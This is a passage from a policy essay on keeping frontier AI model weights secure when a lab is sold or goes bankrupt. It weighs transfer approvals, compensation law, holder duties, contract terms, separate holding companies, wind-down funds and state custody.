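If only the leading labs could pass the inspection, every failed company's model would go to one of its largest rivals. The rule could reduce this problem by letting a smaller company buy the model but leave the files with an approved host, so that it could run the model for its customers without building a secure data centre. Many of the obvious hosts, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, also compete in AI, so the contract would have to stop them from using the weights themselves. Competition authorities could still object to a sale to a rival.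 A narrow rule that lapses as open models catch up would at least affect fewer sales.

**Claims for compensation.** The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as such property, so weights might too. But if the government blocks a sale to one buyer, the owner still has the model and other possible buyers. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court held that the government could ban the sale of eagle feathers without compensating owners, even those who had acquired them lawfully before the ban. Creditors would have a much stronger claim if the government seized the weights for its own use.

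Destruction is harder to classify. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Court let Virginia cut down diseased cedar trees to protect apple orchards without paying for them. The government could make the same argument about a model that endangered power networks, but it would need strong evidence of the danger. In the *Monsanto* case, the company had no claim over data it had submitted knowing how the law would let the government use it. Similarly, a lender that made its loan after Congress passed a transfer rule would have a weak claim, but the government might need to pay lenders with older loans.

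A seller might also argue that the rule restricts free speech. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They also think that limits on releasing open models or offering access to a model would be a prior restraint, a ban imposed before anyone has spoken. A rule that applied only to private transfers of closed weights should therefore be easier to defend than the release approvals the government already uses.

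### Duties on every later holder

The clause that New York removed in 2026 would have transferred a developer's duties to a buyer of all the rights in a model. Dean Ball's draft federal statute would instead count anyone who substantially modifies existing weights as a developer. This would settle the uncertainty in California's law about buyers that retrain a model, but a buyer that ran the model unchanged would still have no duties.

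A law could avoid both gaps by attaching the duties to the model. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* (2025) describes a bill that would give the Energy Department a role in overseeing AI. The bill covers any system that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and selling a model does not change how many operations its training took.

An illustrative version of the safeguard would require anyone with custody of a closed frontier model to protect it, report a theft, and notify the government before passing on a copy. The FRONTIER Act has a useful definition for the reporting duty. It counts unauthorised access to weights as an incident that the developer must report within 72 hours, even if nobody has yet been harmed.

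Fines do little to a shell company with few assets, but the law could require the holder to post a bond that it would lose if someone stole the weights. Suppose better security costs $2 million a year and cuts the annual chance of theft from 10% to 5%. A bond of more than $40 million would give the holder a financial reason to buy that security, because it would reduce the holder's expected loss by more than $2 million a year. The law could also make the people in charge personally liable. The FRONTIER Act would allow up to ten years in prison for wilfully violating an emergency order. Ball's definition of an affiliate includes anyone with 25% of a company's votes, which would help regulators find the people behind a shell.

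These duties still depend on the government knowing who has the weights. *Congress moves at tech pace* recommends extending the FRONTIER Act's register from large developers to every frontier developer. Extending it further, to everyone who holds the weights, would identify the buyers that comply. A buyer that wanted the model for an attack would not register, but it would be breaking the law from the first day, and prosecutors would not have to prove that it was planning an attack.

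### Contract terms and proof of deletion

A contract can require a licensee to get consent before passing on the weights, allow audits during the licence, and return or delete every copy when the licence ends. These are ordinary commercial terms, and a company with bargaining power can use them without waiting for Congress to act.

Microsoft had that power over Inflection. In an illustrative version of their deal, Microsoft would have made its larger line of credit conditional on Inflection keeping a list of all copies of its weights and passing a yearly security audit. Inflection would also have had to offer the weights to Microsoft before selling them to anyone else. This term would have strengthened Microsoft's market position, so a competition authority might have preferred to let Microsoft object only to insecure buyers.

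Normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and they may prefer to sell their consent. A lender that could object to a buyer with poor security might accept a higher repayment instead. Bankruptcy law can override many of these terms, including most that take effect because a company has become insolvent.

Nobody can prove that every copy is gone, but a company can make hidden copies less likely if it plans for deletion from the start. It can encrypt every stored copy and keep the keys in tamper-resistant hardware. Destroying the keys then makes all those copies useless at once, including forgotten backups. The method fails if someone copied the weights after the computer decrypted them to run the model.

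If a lab limits outgoing traffic from its servers to ten megabits per second, copying a two-terabyte model over the network takes about 18 days instead of a few hours, which gives the security staff time to notice. A service that sends only text can still answer many customers through such a connection. An auditor could also check the records of outgoing traffic for signs of a large transfer. Somebody with access to the building could still carry out a drive, so a deletion certificate would be evidence that no copies remain but would not prove it.

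Sellers can also add a hidden pattern, or fingerprint, to each copy of the weights so that investigators can trace a leaked file to its source, but further training may remove the pattern. These limits are a good reason to make few copies of a new and dangerous model rather than make many and rely on promises to delete them.

### A separate company or a special share

A lab could put its weights out of its creditors' reach before it got into financial trouble. For example, it could transfer each new model to a separate company and receive a licence to run it. That company would have no debts, employ no researchers, and keep the decryption keys. Its independent directors would decide who else could receive a copy. If the lab failed, its creditors would get its other property and perhaps its licence, but not the weights.

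The design also makes a special share more likely to work. Anthropic's founders and trust would lose most of their influence over a sale if Anthropic went bankrupt, but the holder of a special share in a separate, solvent company could still veto a sale of the weights. A government could hold the share, as the US government has done at U.S. Steel since Nippon Steel bought it in 2025.

The veto should cover transfers of the weights but not the decision to file for bankruptcy. In 2016, a Delaware bankruptcy judge refused to let a lender use a special share to stop Intervention Energy from filing. Judges protect a company's access to bankruptcy more strongly than its freedom to sell a particular asset.

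Federal bankruptcy law lets a trustee undo a transfer made in the two years before filing if the company was insolvent and did not get fair value, and state laws often reach further back. If a lab moved its weights a month before filing, a trustee would probably undo the transfer. A judge could also treat the lab and the weights company as one if they shared bank accounts, staff and directors. Lenders might also defeat the plan by making the weights company guarantee the lab's loans.

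In the hypothetical insolvency, putting the weights in a separate company while the lab was healthy would have changed the result. The fund could not have taken a claim on weights the lab did not own, so it would have lent less or charged more. The earlier objection about more expensive credit applies here too, and the cost could be much larger because the lender would lose the collateral entirely, not just some potential buyers for it.

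### Money set aside for a wind-down

Secure storage is cheap compared with running a frontier lab. In an illustrative budget, twelve guards and engineers cost $3.6 million a year, and storage, audits and legal advice cost another $1.4 million. Two years would cost $10 million, about what the hypothetical lab spends in two weeks. Character.AI was losing nearly $10 million a month before it filed for bankruptcy.

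A lab would pay money into a trust before training a frontier model, much as reactor owners set aside funds for decommissioning. It would also write a plan listing every copy of the weights, the people who could use the keys, and a custodian willing to take over. The trustee could pay only that custodian, so the lab's creditors could not claim the money. A regulator could enforce the arrangement by barring labs without a fund from starting large training runs.

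The plan should begin before the company runs out of money. If labs had to start it when they had six months of running costs left, the invented lab would have started when its cash fell to $120 million. With no revenue, that would have been four and a half months before it filed for bankruptcy. Most of the staff who knew where the copies were would still have been there. Managers might delay anyway, for fear that customers and investors would take the announcement as a sign of failure. A confidential notice to the regulator would reduce that fear.

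The lab or the custodian might destroy a model that researchers could learn from, or that defenders could use to find weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic has promised to keep its old models, partly for research. A custodian could preserve a model but make it unusable by encrypting the file and splitting the key. With a standard method called secret sharing, for example, five organisations could each hold one piece of the key. Any three could reconstruct it, but any two together would learn nothing about it.

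Splitting the decryption key among several organisations reduces the risk of theft. Suppose five organisations each hold a piece, any three pieces are enough to rebuild the key, and each organisation has an independent 5% chance of losing its piece to a thief over ten years. The chance that a thief gets at least three pieces is about 0.12%, compared with 5% if one organisation held the whole key. The real advantage would be smaller, because the same attack might work on several organisations at once. Splitting the key also does not protect copies of the weights made before they were encrypted.

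For the most dangerous models, the plan could require deletion after a fixed period unless an independent panel found a research use that justified the risk. Deletion is irreversible, so waiting makes sense if the storage is secure and paid for, but less sense if nobody can fund it.

### The state as custodian of last resort

None of these measures guarantees that an acceptable buyer will appear. If none does, the government could take over the weights, much as British special administration puts a court-appointed manager in charge of a failed energy supplier. For example, a federal laboratory could hold the files offline while the bankrupt company kept title to them. The company could later sell the model to an approved buyer, and creditors would get the proceeds.

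Holding the files costs the government far less than buying the model, though creditors might still claim compensation for the delay. If the government always paid the full market price, lenders would expect a rescue and lend less carefully. A small fixed payment, announced in advance, would give creditors some compensation without encouraging careless lending. In the hypothetical insolvency, the government would need to step in within six weeks, before the lab's cash ran out, so it would need to already have somewhere to store the files and the legal power to collect them.

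State custody also creates risks. An intelligence agency could find the model useful for surveillance or attacks and be reluctant to keep it switched off. The agency might also fail to keep the model secure, and a store of several failed labs' models would be an attractive target. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a hacking tool from the US National Security Agency. Within weeks, attackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

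A law could reduce these risks by forbidding the custodian to run the model and by splitting the key among the laboratory, a court and an independent inspector. It could also require deletion by a set date. But a later government could change the law, or an official could ignore it in a crisis, so state custody is hard to justify if an approved private holder is available. If the only alternative is an abandoned server or an unvetted owner, state custody looks like the smaller risk.

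### How each safeguard would perform

The table shows how the illustrative versions of the safeguards would apply to the three situations if the law had taken effect, or the company had made the arrangement, well before the deal.

| Safeguard | Licence-and-hire deal like Inflection's | Auction like Character.AI's | Invented insolvency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before transfer | Little effect, because Inflection's models were probably below the 10²⁶ threshold; no control over hiring | Little effect, because the models were largely adapted from open-weight ones | Stops the fund's new company, unless it uses an approved host |
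| Duties on every holder | None below the threshold; above it, binds both companies | None on capability grounds; privacy and chatbot laws still apply | Binds the winner and later buyers, but needs a bond or personal liability to deter a shell |
| Contract terms | Strong, if Microsoft uses its position as licensee and lender | Weak, because the seller wants the highest bid | Weak against the fund, though the cloud host's contract could require deletion |
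| Separate company with a veto | Its directors can set security terms for the licence | Keeps the weights out of the sale, at a cost to creditors | Strong, because the fund's loan never reaches the weights |
| Wind-down fund | Helps protect the copy that stays behind | Useful mainly if the judge excludes a model from the sale | Pays for two years of storage |
| State custodian | No need | No need, with two willing bidders | Takes the files if no approved buyer appears in time |

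The first two safeguards do poorly in the first two columns because of the computing threshold. Lowering it to 10²⁵ operations would probably have covered Inflection's models, but also many models that are no longer dangerous. Testing what a model can do would be more accurate, but somebody would have to run the test before each sale. The government could use the threshold to decide which sellers must notify it, and then test only the models that no open-weight model matches.

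### What labs could do without Congress

Congress is unlikely to settle any of this quickly. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI legislation has largely stalled, though Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and want to pass a bill. They may face resistance from the White House. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it and could conveniently add owners to the definition of a frontier developer then.

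Amodei argues that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, leaving states free to go further in most areas. If Congress accepted that, California or New York could add its own transfer rule. A lab could probably avoid one state's rule by moving its servers and staff, but not easily if the rule applied to every lab that did business in the state.

The labs could set up separate companies, contract terms and wind-down funds now, without any new law. But a lab has little immediate reason to do so until it is failing, and by then it no longer has the money. Investors and cloud companies could insist on these safeguards earlier, when they still have something the lab wants. A cloud company might also benefit, since with a clear plan it would know what to do with the weights on its servers if the lab stopped paying.
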